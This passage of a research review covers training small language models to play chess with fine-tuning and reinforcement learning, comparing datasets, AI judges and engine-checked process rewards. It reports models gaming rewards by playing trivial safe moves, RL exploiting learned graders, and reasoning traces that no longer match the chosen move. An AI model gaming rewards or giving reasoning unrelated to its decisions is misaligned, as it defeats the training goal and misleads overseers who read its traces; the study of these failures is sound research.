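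This was a limited test of whether better reasoning examples help, because it used only 1,000 traces and o3's work contained errors. The sample trace, for example, rules out a queen move to h5 as illegal, then lists it as a candidate. Liu and colleagues used 21,278 traces from several models and kept only those that ended in one of the engine's top three moves. Training on these traces, after a first round of SFT on general chess text, raised the share of top-three moves from 13.4% to 23.4% before any RL.

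### Predicting the board and comparing two moves

Hwang and colleagues then tested the original models, without any chess training, on two tasks. They included both the base models and the instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow instructions. In the board-state task, a model receives a FEN and one to five legal moves and must write the FEN of the resulting position. In the second task, it must choose the better of two moves in positions from a dataset called MATE.

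| Model | Board state, both versions | MATE, base | MATE, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 12.7% | 52.4% |

On MATE, the instruction-tuned models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The base models scored lower, probably because they follow format instructions less well and so gave many unusable answers.

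The zeros on the board-state task are harder to interpret because writing an exact FEN is demanding. Take the example position from the first section, before and after a1a8:

`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/R5K1 w - - 0 1`

`R5k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/6K1 b - - 1 1`

The model has to move the rook, recount the empty squares in two rows, change the side to move and raise the half-move count, but leave the move number unchanged. If the whole string must match, a model that places every piece correctly but doesn't update the half-move count gets no credit. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show whether a model has no knowledge of the board or makes a small mistake every time.

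A test by Liu and colleagues allows partial credit. The model receives a FEN and a square, names the piece on that square and lists its legal moves. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, had some knowledge of the board, but it was poor. It named the piece correctly 36.0% of the time. Only 14.1% of the moves it listed were legal, and it found 18.8% of the legal moves.

### How MATE was built

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, built MATE from about 1 million positions in Lichess games and puzzles. For each position, they chose two plausible moves whose Stockfish scores differed by more than a set threshold. Some versions of the task add an explanation to each move:

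- **Strategy.** Chess experts, including players of world-champion level, wrote rules for choosing one of five themes: material, piece activity, pawn structure, space or king safety. Each theme has about 20 stock phrasings.
- **Tactic.** Stockfish supplies a short line of play, followed by a factual description of the resulting position.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B for each version. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of OpenAI's o1-preview, the best commercial model the team tested.

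| Explanations in the prompt | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 56.4% |
| Strategy | 89.7% | 65.4% |
| Tactic | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Both | 95.2% | 76.6% |

They conclude that language improves chess reasoning. But the models received the explanations at test time too, so the 95.2% partly measures how well they read supplied analysis. In one sample, the text for the better move includes a line of play that ends with "Checkmate!". GPT-4 correctly chose that move and simply cited the supplied line. o1-preview tried to verify the line and answered incorrectly. It rejected the line because a black pawn stood on g7, the square where the queen gives mate, but the queen can capture that pawn, so the mate is real.

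The 63.5% accuracy without explanations better indicates what fine-tuning taught the model about chess. It is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, despite training on so many positions. The gains from explanations were also fragile. With three candidate moves instead of two, the fine-tuned models' accuracy with both explanations fell to 54.8%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

### Legal moves with and without a list

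Earlier work had shown that small models can learn to produce legal moves. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, tested ten untuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, and none gave a legal move in any of 1,000 positions. After fine-tuning on a million examples, a model with 125 million parameters almost always gave legal moves.

Memorization probably explains much of this success. Fauber's 10 million examples included only about 80,000 different combinations of board and move, and common openings appeared in both the training and test data. On less familiar problems, which asked for a check or checkmate in one move, only about 60% of the model's moves were legal and about 12% were both legal and correct. When Fauber let the model try up to 100 times for a legal move and made its choices more random, over 99% of its moves were legal but only 24% solved the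 problem, which suggests that its first answers somewhat understated its ability.

Liu and colleagues measured both legality and move quality on 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt.

| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top three, with list | Top three, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 100% | – | 14.8% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
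| Qwen3-8B after chess training | 92.9% | 87.6% | 40.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

When given a list of legal moves, Qwen3-8B appears to know the rules, but its moves are no better than random ones. Without the list, fewer than one in ten of its moves are legal. Researchers who always supply the list, as Hwang and colleagues did in their main experiments, can therefore miss a basic gap in a model's knowledge. After chess training, the model usually made legal moves without the list, but it chose top-three moves only half as often as it did with the list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may depend on memorisation.

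The three stronger models chose top-three moves slightly more often without the list. GPT-4.1's puzzle score rose from 7.2% to 15.9% without it. Liu and colleagues noticed that some models pick a move from the list without analysis. In their example, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters immediately chooses a pawn move when it has the list. Without the list, it compares five candidates and chooses a bishop move, which Liu and colleagues consider better, although both moves pass up a free pawn.

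### Does missing chess knowledge explain the ceiling?

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models stalled because they had seen too little chess before fine-tuning, and that RL can strengthen existing knowledge but not create it. They contrast chess with mathematics, which is common in pretraining text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's much higher score without a reasoning trace fits this idea. So does an experiment in which Liu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT. That round used general chess text, such as forum discussions and exercises in reading the board. Without it, the share of legal moves before RL fell from 57% to 51% when the model was not given a list of legal moves, and the model then failed to produce valid outputs during RL.

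Liu and colleagues' results before and after RL support only part of the explanation. In the test on single pieces, the share of listed moves that were legal barely changed, from 51.9% to 52.6%, and the share of legal moves found rose only from 45.3% to 50.1%. This is consistent with RL adding little knowledge of the board. But the share of top-three moves rose from 23.4% to 40.2% over the same training, so weak board knowledge did not stop the model from choosing better moves.

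Good board knowledge is not enough to solve chess puzzles either. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, identified every piece in the test and found 99.9% of the legal moves, but solved only 11.2% of the puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 found 98.4% of the legal moves and solved 8.4% of the puzzles. Formatting errors may explain some of DeepSeek-R1's failures, since 30.8% of its attempts in full games were unreadable, compared with only 2.1% of Doubao's. Hwang and colleagues used different puzzles, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 25–30% ceiling. But even in the easiest group of puzzles, Doubao solved only 27.3%, while o3 solved 97.9%.

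The ceiling also may not apply to other training methods, since later fine-tuned models of similar size scored higher on their own puzzle sets. Hwang and colleagues' RL run lasted only 150 training steps, compared with 1,750 for Liu and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues also ran their two knowledge tests only on the original models, so the results don't show what the models still lacked when progress stopped.

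"Chess knowledge" here also means both knowing the rules and recognising a good move. Doubao's results show that a model can know the rules but still be poor at recognising good moves. When a model fails to recognise the better move in the MATE test, it may not know the tactical pattern or may be unable to work out the next few moves, and the test can't show which. Only not knowing the pattern would clearly be a lack of knowledge rather than of reasoning skill.

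## Training on single best moves or on whole lines of play: the San Diego experiments

Hwang and colleagues varied the reward and found that puzzle accuracy levelled off. At the University of California, San Diego, Dionisopoulos and colleagues varied what the model learned before RL. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different kinds of chess data, ran RL on each copy, and compared the reasoning traces as well as the moves. Copies trained to name the best move at once and copies trained to write out a whole line of play both became fairly strong. But after RL, the copy trained mainly on single moves often gave a sensible move that had little to do with its reasoning trace.

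### The datasets and the four tasks

The researchers began with nine small runs, each with 15 million tokens of SFT and about 8,000 RL samples. A single best move takes only four tokens, so 15 million tokens cover many more positions with bare moves than with prose.

In all but one of these runs, RL trained the model on four tasks: free choice (Predict Move in the paper), scored from 0 to 1 by the move's rank; picking the best of five moves; picking the worst of five; and listing one piece's legal moves. None of the task scores depends on the reasoning trace.

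The table shows how eight of the small runs did at free choice after RL. The average rank counts legal moves only.

| Main data | What the model learned to write | Legal | Average rank | Trivial moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection Sampling | Traces from Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model, that led to good answers | 73% | 0.60 | 48% |
| Factual Board Answering | Short answers about pieces and legal moves | 72% | 0.54 | 40% |
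| Guided Synthetic | A larger model's explanation of an engine's line | 71% | 0.54 | 42% |
| Verbalized Alpha-Beta Pruning | A search that a program put into English | 67% | 0.53 | 46% |
| Best Move | The engine's best move and nothing else | 93% | 0.71 | 31% |
| Best Line | Four to six half-moves and a change in score | 85% | 0.63 | 64% |
| Best Move with other types | A mixture of nearly all the data | 90% | 0.71 | 14% |
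| Best Line with other types | A mixture of nearly all the data | 89% | 0.64 | 32% |

A trivial move pushes a pawn on the edge of the board or shuffles the king or a rook sideways. Such moves are usually legal and rarely terrible, so a weak model can raise its reward by playing them. The clearest example is the ninth run, whose only task was free choice. During RL, its share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, but the average rank of those moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and the share of trivial moves rose from 4% to 55%.

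The Factual Board Answering result fits the earlier evidence that knowing the board is not enough to play well. After SFT on this data, the model scored 59.8% on new questions about the board, compared with 40.6% for the model trained on Maverick's traces, but it still played no better after RL.

### One move or six

A Best Move sample shows the model a board and asks for an immediate answer. The whole of the desired output in one published sample is:

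`f4g2`

A Best Line sample asks for the likely continuation instead:

`e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4 [Δ-21]`

The two sides alternate, and the last item means the engine's evaluation changes by −21 centipawns over the line. The fifth move starts from g6, where the third move put a piece from h5. The sixth starts from d2, where the second move ended. Unlike a Best Move sample, this sample requires the model to keep track of how the position changes, because the prompt shows only the board before the first move.

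Dionisopoulos and colleagues describe the difference in terms borrowed from RL theory. A Best Move sample trains a policy, π(a|s), which is the probability of choosing move a in position s. A Best Line sample also gives practice in predicting the next position, and in judging how good a position is, written V(s). They treat the opponent's reply as part of how the position changes, so four to six half-moves cover two or three of the player's own turns. If each turn earns the resulting change in the engine's evaluation, the rewards over n turns add up to

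$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[V(s_{t+k+1})-V(s_{t+k})\right]=V(s_{t+n})-V(s_t)$$

The intermediate evaluations cancel, so one number at the end of the line is enough. But the model may learn less from that number than from the moves. The engine's evaluation should hardly change if both sides play its best moves, and a change of −21 doesn't show which side is winning.

### Why a written-out search was poor training data

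Engines such as Stockfish use alpha-beta pruning to save work. They score each candidate move by the opponent's most damaging reply, so they can drop a candidate once a single reply makes it worse than one already examined. The San Diego researchers wrote a program that built small search trees with Stockfish's evaluations and turned them into English using a large bank of phrases. The text contains candidate moves, replies, rejected lines and a final choice, and the researchers describe it as free of hallucinations.

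It trained a weaker player than Maverick's error-prone traces did, even though it looks like an ideal template for a trace. After RL, 67% of the model's free-choice moves were legal and their average rank was 0.53, compared with 73% and 0.60 for the model trained on Maverick's traces. The model did become better at listing a piece's legal moves, scoring 0.58 against 0.44, so the damage was not general.

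Dionisopoulos and colleagues' explanation is that most of the text has little to do with chess. To estimate each dataset's "chess information density", they trained a much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on 4 million tokens of it for two passes, then measured how well the model predicted held-out samples. They counted a token as trivial if the model gave it a probability above 0.995. Many tokens in the written-out searches were trivial because the model had memorised the stock phrases. Further training on tokens the model already predicts almost perfectly changes very little, so much of the training is wasted.

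Unpredictable text isn't necessarily informative about chess, though. The Guided Synthetic explanations had far fewer trivial tokens, because a language model wrote them in varied wording, but they led to almost the same quality of play. The written-out searches may have another weakness, because they are full of evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching, and a model imitating the text can only guess these numbers.

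### Strong play with and without a matching trace

For the larger runs, the researchers used the two mixtures built around Best Move and Best Line, each with 60 million tokens of SFT and about 16,000 RL samples. They also trained a third model on the Best Move mixture and then on the Best Line mixture before RL. The table compares the results after RL with those of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

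| Measure | Best Move mixture | Best Line mixture | Both in turn | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: legal moves | 98% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Free choice: average rank | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Free choice: trivial moves | 12% | 25% | 22% | 2% |
| Best of five | 60% | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| Worst of five | 58% | 62% | 64% | 79% |
| Listing legal moves | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
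| Trace quality before RL (1–10) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | – |
| Trace quality after RL (1–10) | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |

When free to choose any move, the original Qwen model made a legal one only 8% of the time. It picked the best of five moves in 19% of positions, about as often as random guessing would. All three fine-tuned models did far better. With 400 test samples per task, the differences between them in the best-of-five task are too small to support firm conclusions, but the Best Move mixture has a clearer lead over the Best Line mixture in free choice.

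The two mixtures differed in trace quality, which fell by more than half during RL for the Best Move model and hardly changed for the Best Line model. The moves alone did not suggest this difference.

One published output from the Best Move model received the lowest possible score for agreement between trace and answer. The trace first mentions moving the king or using the rooks. It gives f2 as a safe square for the king, but adds that king moves require care. It then mentions "activating" the rooks, without naming a rook or a square. A second reasoning block is empty, and the answer that follows is the pawn move b2b3.

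The trace contains no mention of the pawn, no comparison with the king move, and no reason to reject the rook moves. A reader guessing the answer from the trace would probably choose the king move to f2. The model's answer is also not one of the trivial moves that weak models fall back on, since the b-pawn is not on the edge of the board. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that the model often gave nontrivial answers disconnected from its trace, and that longer outputs don't explain its improvement.

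The small runs make the role of Best Line data less clear. With Best Line as the main data, trace quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 during RL, almost as low as the 2.1 in the matching Best Move run. With the other types mixed in, it fell from 4.7 to 3.1, while the matching Best Move run ended at 2.4. The large gap appears only in the larger runs, and each mixture had only one such run. Best Line data alone therefore did not keep traces consistent with moves, and the result may depend on the amount of data, on the mixture, or partly on chance.

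### How far to trust gpt-oss-120b as a judge

The model gpt-oss-120b scored outputs from 400 free-choice positions, giving each output a score from 1 to 10 for efficacy, efficiency and "faithfulness". The trace quality in the table is the average of the three. Since no score can be below 1, the Best Move model's average of 2.2 means that its faithfulness score must have averaged below 5.

The judge's assessment of "faithfulness" measured consistency, the agreement between trace and answer. If a trace points to a king move but the model plays b2b3, that inconsistency shows the trace can't be a full account of how the model chose. Consistency is much weaker evidence that a trace is faithful, because the Best Line model could still have chosen its moves before it wrote anything.

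The judge was also not asked to check facts, so a fluent argument can score well even if it misdescribes the position. The original Qwen model had a trace quality of 6.3, higher than any of the fine-tuned models, although only 12% of the moves mentioned in its traces were legal.

To validate the judge, two of the researchers, both experts, scored traces without knowing which model had written them. For faithfulness, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with one expert's, over 96 traces, and 0.43 with the other's, over 73. Faithfulness was the most reliable of the three measures, as the correlations were lower for efficacy (0.41 and 0.24) and efficiency (0.31 and 0.34). All these correlations are statistically significant, but that rules out only a complete lack of agreement. Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other.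 The judge may be good enough to compare averages over hundreds of traces, but its score for a single trace is much less reliable.

Tests of other AI judges give more reason for caution. Mittal and Arike (*C2-Faith*, 2026) took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. They replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one, and tested whether GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini could find it. The judges reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but identified the exact step in only 56–68%. They also reported errors in 40–55% of the solutions that had none. When Mittal and Arike instead deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still rated the reasoning about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

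Judging a chess trace's efficacy is harder than checking its consistency, which only requires the judge to work out which move the trace favours, not whether that move is good. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that evaluating a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than evaluating an answer. The judge was also not clearly a better player than the three large fine-tuned models. It was much better at picking the worst of five moves, but its free-choice moves ranked lower on average than theirs.

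A judge that is uniformly too harsh or too lenient can't explain why one model's scores collapsed and another's did not, but a bias towards a certain style could, if RL gave the two models different styles. The judge may also score text like its own more highly. The researchers excluded gpt-oss-120b's outputs from the validation for this reason, but that model had also helped to write the Guided Synthetic data, so the bias could still affect scores for models trained on it.

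The scores for Guided Synthetic are the least stable. An earlier version of *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*, by Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, gave that model a trace quality of 6.1 after RL, the highest of any fine-tuned model, and named Guided Synthetic alongside Best Line as data that led to faithful reasoning. The later version lists 2.4 and drops the claim about Guided Synthetic, although the model's other results are the same. The revision could equally reflect a corrected mistake or inconsistent scoring by the judge. It hardly affects the main comparison, because in the earlier version the Best Move mixture fell from 5.7 to 2.2 and the Best Line mixture only from 5.7 to 5.3.

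Researchers can avoid AI judges if the model writes its trace in a fixed format, because a program can then compare the move recommended in the trace with the final move.

### More legal moves in less coherent traces

Dionisopoulos and colleagues measured hallucination separately. Llama 4 Maverick read the 400 traces and listed every move that the model attributed to its own side and every piece that it placed on a square. A chess program then checked the two lists against the board. The hallucination rate is

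$$1-\frac{\text{correct moves}+\text{correct pieces}}{\text{all moves}+\text{all pieces}}$$

This method can count a true statement as false. For example, if a trace proposes a2a4 followed by a4a5, the second move is illegal on the current board but legal once the first has been played. The researchers found such cases rare.

Hallucination generally fell during RL, even though no reward depended on it. The share of mentioned moves that were legal rose in every run:

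| Model | Legal moves in traces before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Best Move mixture | 48% | 83% |
| Best Line mixture | 48% | 88% |
| Both in turn | 47% | 90% |

The figure for gpt-oss-120b was 70%. In the Best Move model, RL sharply reduced hallucinated moves, which are one aspect of step accuracy, but consistency collapsed. Whether RL would have appeared to improve the reasoning therefore depends on which of the two was tested.

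A trace can also have a high share of legal moves when its reasoning is very thin. The trace that ended in b2b3 contains just one specific suggestion, king to f2. If that move is legal, the trace scores 100%, and a phrase like "activating our rooks" doesn't lower the score because it is too vague to check. Similarly, in the single-task run, the share of legal moves in the traces rose from 33% to 76% as the model played more and more trivial moves, which are easy to name correctly. The measure also leaves out claims about what a move achieves, which need an engine to check.

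### Why the traces and moves came apart

The researchers suggest that the Best Move model has strong hidden skill but reasons poorly in words. It may identify a good move directly and then write a trace that often fails to justify the decision it has already made. They suggest that the Best Line model has learned how positions change and how to judge them, and can use this knowledge in its traces.

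The first half of this explanation fits the training data, since each Best Move sample asks for a good move with no reasoning. It also fits the way GRPO works. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, the advantage of a sound trace is proportional to α − β, the difference between the success rates of sound and unsound traces. If the model finds its move regardless of what it writes, this difference is close to zero and RL barely favours sound traces. The San Diego researchers had also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so little kept the traces from changing. However, the Best Line model had the same settings, so the settings alone can't explain why the two models differed.

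The evidence that Best Line data gives a model a better grasp of the board is mixed. On 1,000 new factual questions about the board, the Best Line model led before RL, with 60.9% against 39.5% for the Best Move model. After RL, the Best Move model led despite its incoherent traces, with 71.1% against 64.7%. Its score before RL may have been low because of formatting, since the smaller model trained on a Best Move mixture failed to follow the instructions on two kinds of question and scored zero on them.

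Results on unusual checkmate problems favour the Best Line explanation. These problems use arrangements of pieces that rarely occur in normal games and were not included in the RL training. The score rose during RL in all four runs that used Best Line as main data, from 10.7% to 14.8% in the best case. It fell in all eight other runs, including the large Best Move run, where it went from 7.0% to 5.3%. Some of the changes are tiny, but the pattern suggests that training on whole lines helps a model generalise to unfamiliar positions.

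The Best Line model's traces might also have been consistent because it had less hidden skill. Its free-choice moves were weaker, so it may have relied more on what it wrote. The model trained on both mixtures is evidence against this, since it was the strongest player and still had a trace quality of 4.8. But it was trained on the Best Line mixture last, and the most recent SFT data may have had the most influence on how it wrote. Training in the reverse order would help separate these explanations. So would testing the Best Move model without a trace. If it usually gave the same move as it did with one, the hidden-skill explanation would be much stronger.

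### Predicting the result of RL

RL takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to know in advance which fine-tuned model will benefit from it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that three measurements of a model after SFT each predicted its average score after RL: its average score before RL, the share of moves it mentioned that were legal, and the judged quality of its traces.

Each prediction rests on at most twelve runs, so the three large runs heavily influence it. They had the best trace quality after SFT, at 4.9 to 5.1, compared with 4.2 to 4.7 for the small runs. They also had at least four times as much SFT and twice as many RL samples, which alone could explain their better results. Among the small runs, trace quality predicted results poorly. The single-task run had one of the higher scores after SFT, 4.6, but ended with only 19% on the best-of-five task, which it had not practised.

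Experiments in other subjects independently support the idea. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph problems, sometimes with as few as eight examples. Models whose steps supported their answers before RL tended to improve on new problems. Others quickly reached high rewards in training through steps that did not justify their answers, and improved much less on new problems. Variety in a model's outputs did not by itself predict success.

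However, Rahman and colleagues also found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model needed SFT on written reasoning to generalise from such limited training, and that SFT on final solutions alone failed. In chess, training on bare moves produced some of the best results. These findings are compatible because the large Best Move mixture included written traces and the chess models had thousands of RL samples with reliable rewards. The Best Move model also got worse on unusual checkmates, which resembles the poor generalisation that Rahman and colleagues describe.

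All the San Diego fine-tuning experiments aimed at strong play started with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a model with more chess knowledge or better verbal reasoning might respond differently to the same data. The final model played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect the cause was weak opening play, since they had trained the model mostly on middlegame and endgame positions to discourage trivial moves.

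## Checking each claim in the trace against an engine: verifiable process supervision

Dionisopoulos and colleagues used an AI judge to score chess traces after training. Researchers in mathematics had already used graders during training to reward models for correct steps as well as correct answers. In chess, an engine can do much of this grading if the model writes its trace in a format a program can read.

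### From human graders to fixed rules

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of feedback on final answers and feedback on reasoning steps. They found that feedback on final answers was enough to make wrong answers rare and needed fewer labels, but that making wrong steps rare required feedback on the steps or something close to it.

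In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained some graders with a label for each step of a mathematical solution and others with one label for the whole solution. Step labels produced better graders at every amount of data tested. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8%. The step labels were expensive because people had to check every step. In a smaller comparison, a large grader supplied the labels instead. Its labels for whole solutions worked better for training than labels from an answer key, probably because it could reject a solution that reached the correct answer through wrong steps.

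Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, define the two kinds of grader. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that step t is correct, given the question q and the earlier steps:

$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

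A PRM is a neural network, and RL can exploit its mistakes. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, explain that a PRM usually learns from a fixed set of solutions. During RL, the model begins to write solutions unlike those in the set. The PRM scores some of them wrongly, and training reinforces the ones it scores too highly. They therefore use the PRM only to decide which solutions to train on. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the solutions with correct answers. Discarding the half of these with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM helped, but not by much. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Save the Good Prefix*, also consider PRM scores noisy, and note that recent tests of PRMs focus on finding the first wrong step.

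Some researchers have since replaced the learned grader with fixed rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a PRM, which predicts whether a step is correct, from a program, which checks it. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, apply such rules to risk-of-bias assessments of clinical studies, where official guidelines prescribe the order of the steps. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language in which a program can test whether a conclusion follows.

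### Teaching the model a format

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, applied rule-based checks to chess in a method they call verifiable process supervision (VPS). Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 reasoning model. *GRPO-VPS* uses the same phrase for a different method, which measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as its trace proceeds.

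No guideline prescribes how to write a chess analysis, so Kim and colleagues began with SFT on 10,000 artificial traces. They took positions with Stockfish evaluations from Lichess and filled in a template for the engine's top three moves. For each move, the template has places for any capture, check or forced mate, the score in pawns, the win rate and the likely continuation. The last sentence names the best move. An invented and shortened trace in this style for the example position might read:

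> First, consider Ra8. It gives check. White has mate in 1. White's win rate is about 100%. Next, consider h3. White's win rate is about 85%. The best move is Ra8.

A program can find phrases such as "win rate is about" by pattern matching and read the number that follows. SFT mainly teaches the model this format. During RL, the program checks the claims and gives each type of claim a score from 0 to 1.

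| Claim | What earns full credit | What earns less |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The right piece on the right square, or no capture if there is none | No credit for a missed or imaginary capture |
| Check | The right answer on whether the move gives check | No credit otherwise |
| Mate | The right number of moves to a forced mate | Some credit for a near miss |
| Pawn score | Within 0.1 pawns of the engine's score | Credit falls to zero at 3 pawns, and the wrong side ahead earns none |
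| Win rate | Within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure | Credit falls to zero at 10 points |
| Continuation | The next four moves match the principal variation | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for successive moves, up to the first mismatch |
| Consistency | The final move has the highest win rate in the trace | No credit otherwise |

If a trace gives a win rate of 80% and the engine's figure is 76.5%, the error is 3.5 points and the score is 1 − (3.5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.66. A continuation with two correct moves followed by a wrong one scores 0.7. A missing claim scores zero, so the model can't avoid a low score by leaving claims out. The consistency check is the only one that doesn't use the rules or the engine, so a trace full of false numbers can still pass it.

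The total reward for an output is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k$$

where R_form rewards the correct output format, R_acc rewards the correct move, r_k is the score for claim type k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. In the experiments, λ was 1.

In the earlier GRPO example, two outputs chose a1a8 and earned the same reward, although one trace included a false claim that the rook captures a queen on a8. Under VPS, the false claim lowers that output's reward, so training favours the other output. The model can also learn from a position in which all its outputs miss the best move, as it can with the dense move reward that Hwang and colleagues used.

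Kim and colleagues ran RL on Lichess puzzles for 300 steps, with 128 positions per step and eight outputs per position. They scored the training positions with Stockfish at depth 25 and the test positions at depth 30.

### From centipawns to a win rate

To check win rates, the researchers convert Stockfish's score with a formula from Lichess, where c is the score in centipawns:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}-1\right)$$

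For an advantage of 3.20 pawns, c is 320:

1. The exponent is −0.00368208 × 320, or about −1.178.
2. e to that power is about 0.308.
3. 2/1.308 − 1 is about 0.529.
4. The win rate is 50 + 50 × 0.529, or about 76.5%.

Kim and colleagues' sample trace pairs the same advantage, +3.20 pawns, with a win rate of 87.03%. By the formula, that win rate would require an advantage of about 5.17 pawns. They don't explain the mismatch. The sample may use a different conversion, or it may combine numbers from two different evaluations. If the engine's score were +3.20, a claim of 87.03% would be 10.6 points too high and would earn no reward. If many of the SFT traces contained such pairs, the model would have learned a scale that RL then penalised.

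Any such scale is partly a convention. Lichess fitted its curve to real games between players rated about 2300. In a Lichess forum thread, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user points out that Stockfish's documentation has a much steeper curve, on which a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning and an almost 50% chance of a draw. A win rate in a trace therefore counts as correct if it agrees with the curve the researchers chose. The order of the moves is less arbitrary, because every such curve rises with the score.

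### Giving more weight to the harder claims

Models learn to make some kinds of claims correctly much faster than others. Spotting a check requires only the rules, while predicting the principal variation requires finding several of the engine's best moves in a row. If the rewards for all claims had equal weight, the model would soon master the easy ones, and training would do less to improve the rest. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the reward weights during training.

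For each claim type, the training program keeps a running average μ_k of recent scores. The remaining room for improvement, or headroom, is h_k = 1 − μ_k, and the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{h_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the hard claims. The table gives an example with T = 0.5 and three claim types, whose average scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

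| Average score | Headroom | Headroom / 0.5 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.06 | 0.54 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the weights would be closer together, at 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. The program then raises any weight below a minimum to that minimum and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so that no claim type drops out.

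Kim and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 and a minimum weight of 0.05 for their seven claim types, which all start at about 0.14. They report that the weight for checks fell to the minimum within 20 steps, while the weight for continuations rose to 0.24. These weights don't fit the listed settings. Headroom can differ by at most 1 between claim types, so at a temperature of 1.0 no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another, yet 0.24 is 4.8 times 0.05. A ratio that large needs a temperature below about 0.64. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

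Adaptive weighting made only a modest difference after SFT on 10,000 traces. It helped more after SFT on a million traces, where the average error in the win rate was 18.7 points, compared with 22.0 under fixed weights. Most of the effect of VPS therefore seems to come from checking the claims rather than from the weighting scheme.

### Equal move accuracy with very different traces

The main comparison covers three versions of each model: SFT only, SFT followed by GRPO with an outcome-only reward, and SFT followed by VPS. Coverage is the share of the engine's top moves that appear among the candidates in the trace. Overlap is the share of moves in the predicted continuations that match the principal variation.

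| Model and training | Move accuracy | Rating | Coverage | Win-rate error (points) | Overlap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT only | 21.2% | 1160 | 20.7% | 31.0 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 53.4% | 1670 | 30.2% | 45.2 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 1706 | 44.1% | 21.8 | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama 8B, SFT only | 21.5% | 996 | 22.6% | 34.6 | 34.1% | 97.8% |
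| Llama 8B, outcome-only | 54.1% | 1670 | 38.5% | 73.2 | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 8B, VPS | 54.5% | 1744 | 50.8% | 28.6 | 36.2% | 98.5% |

Both forms of RL raised move accuracy by almost the same amount, more than 30 percentage points. Blind guessing would score about 4%. However, the scores are not clearly above the ceiling that Hwang and colleagues reported for whole puzzles, because a model that finds single moves 53.4% of the time would find two in a row only about 28% of the time if its successes were independent.

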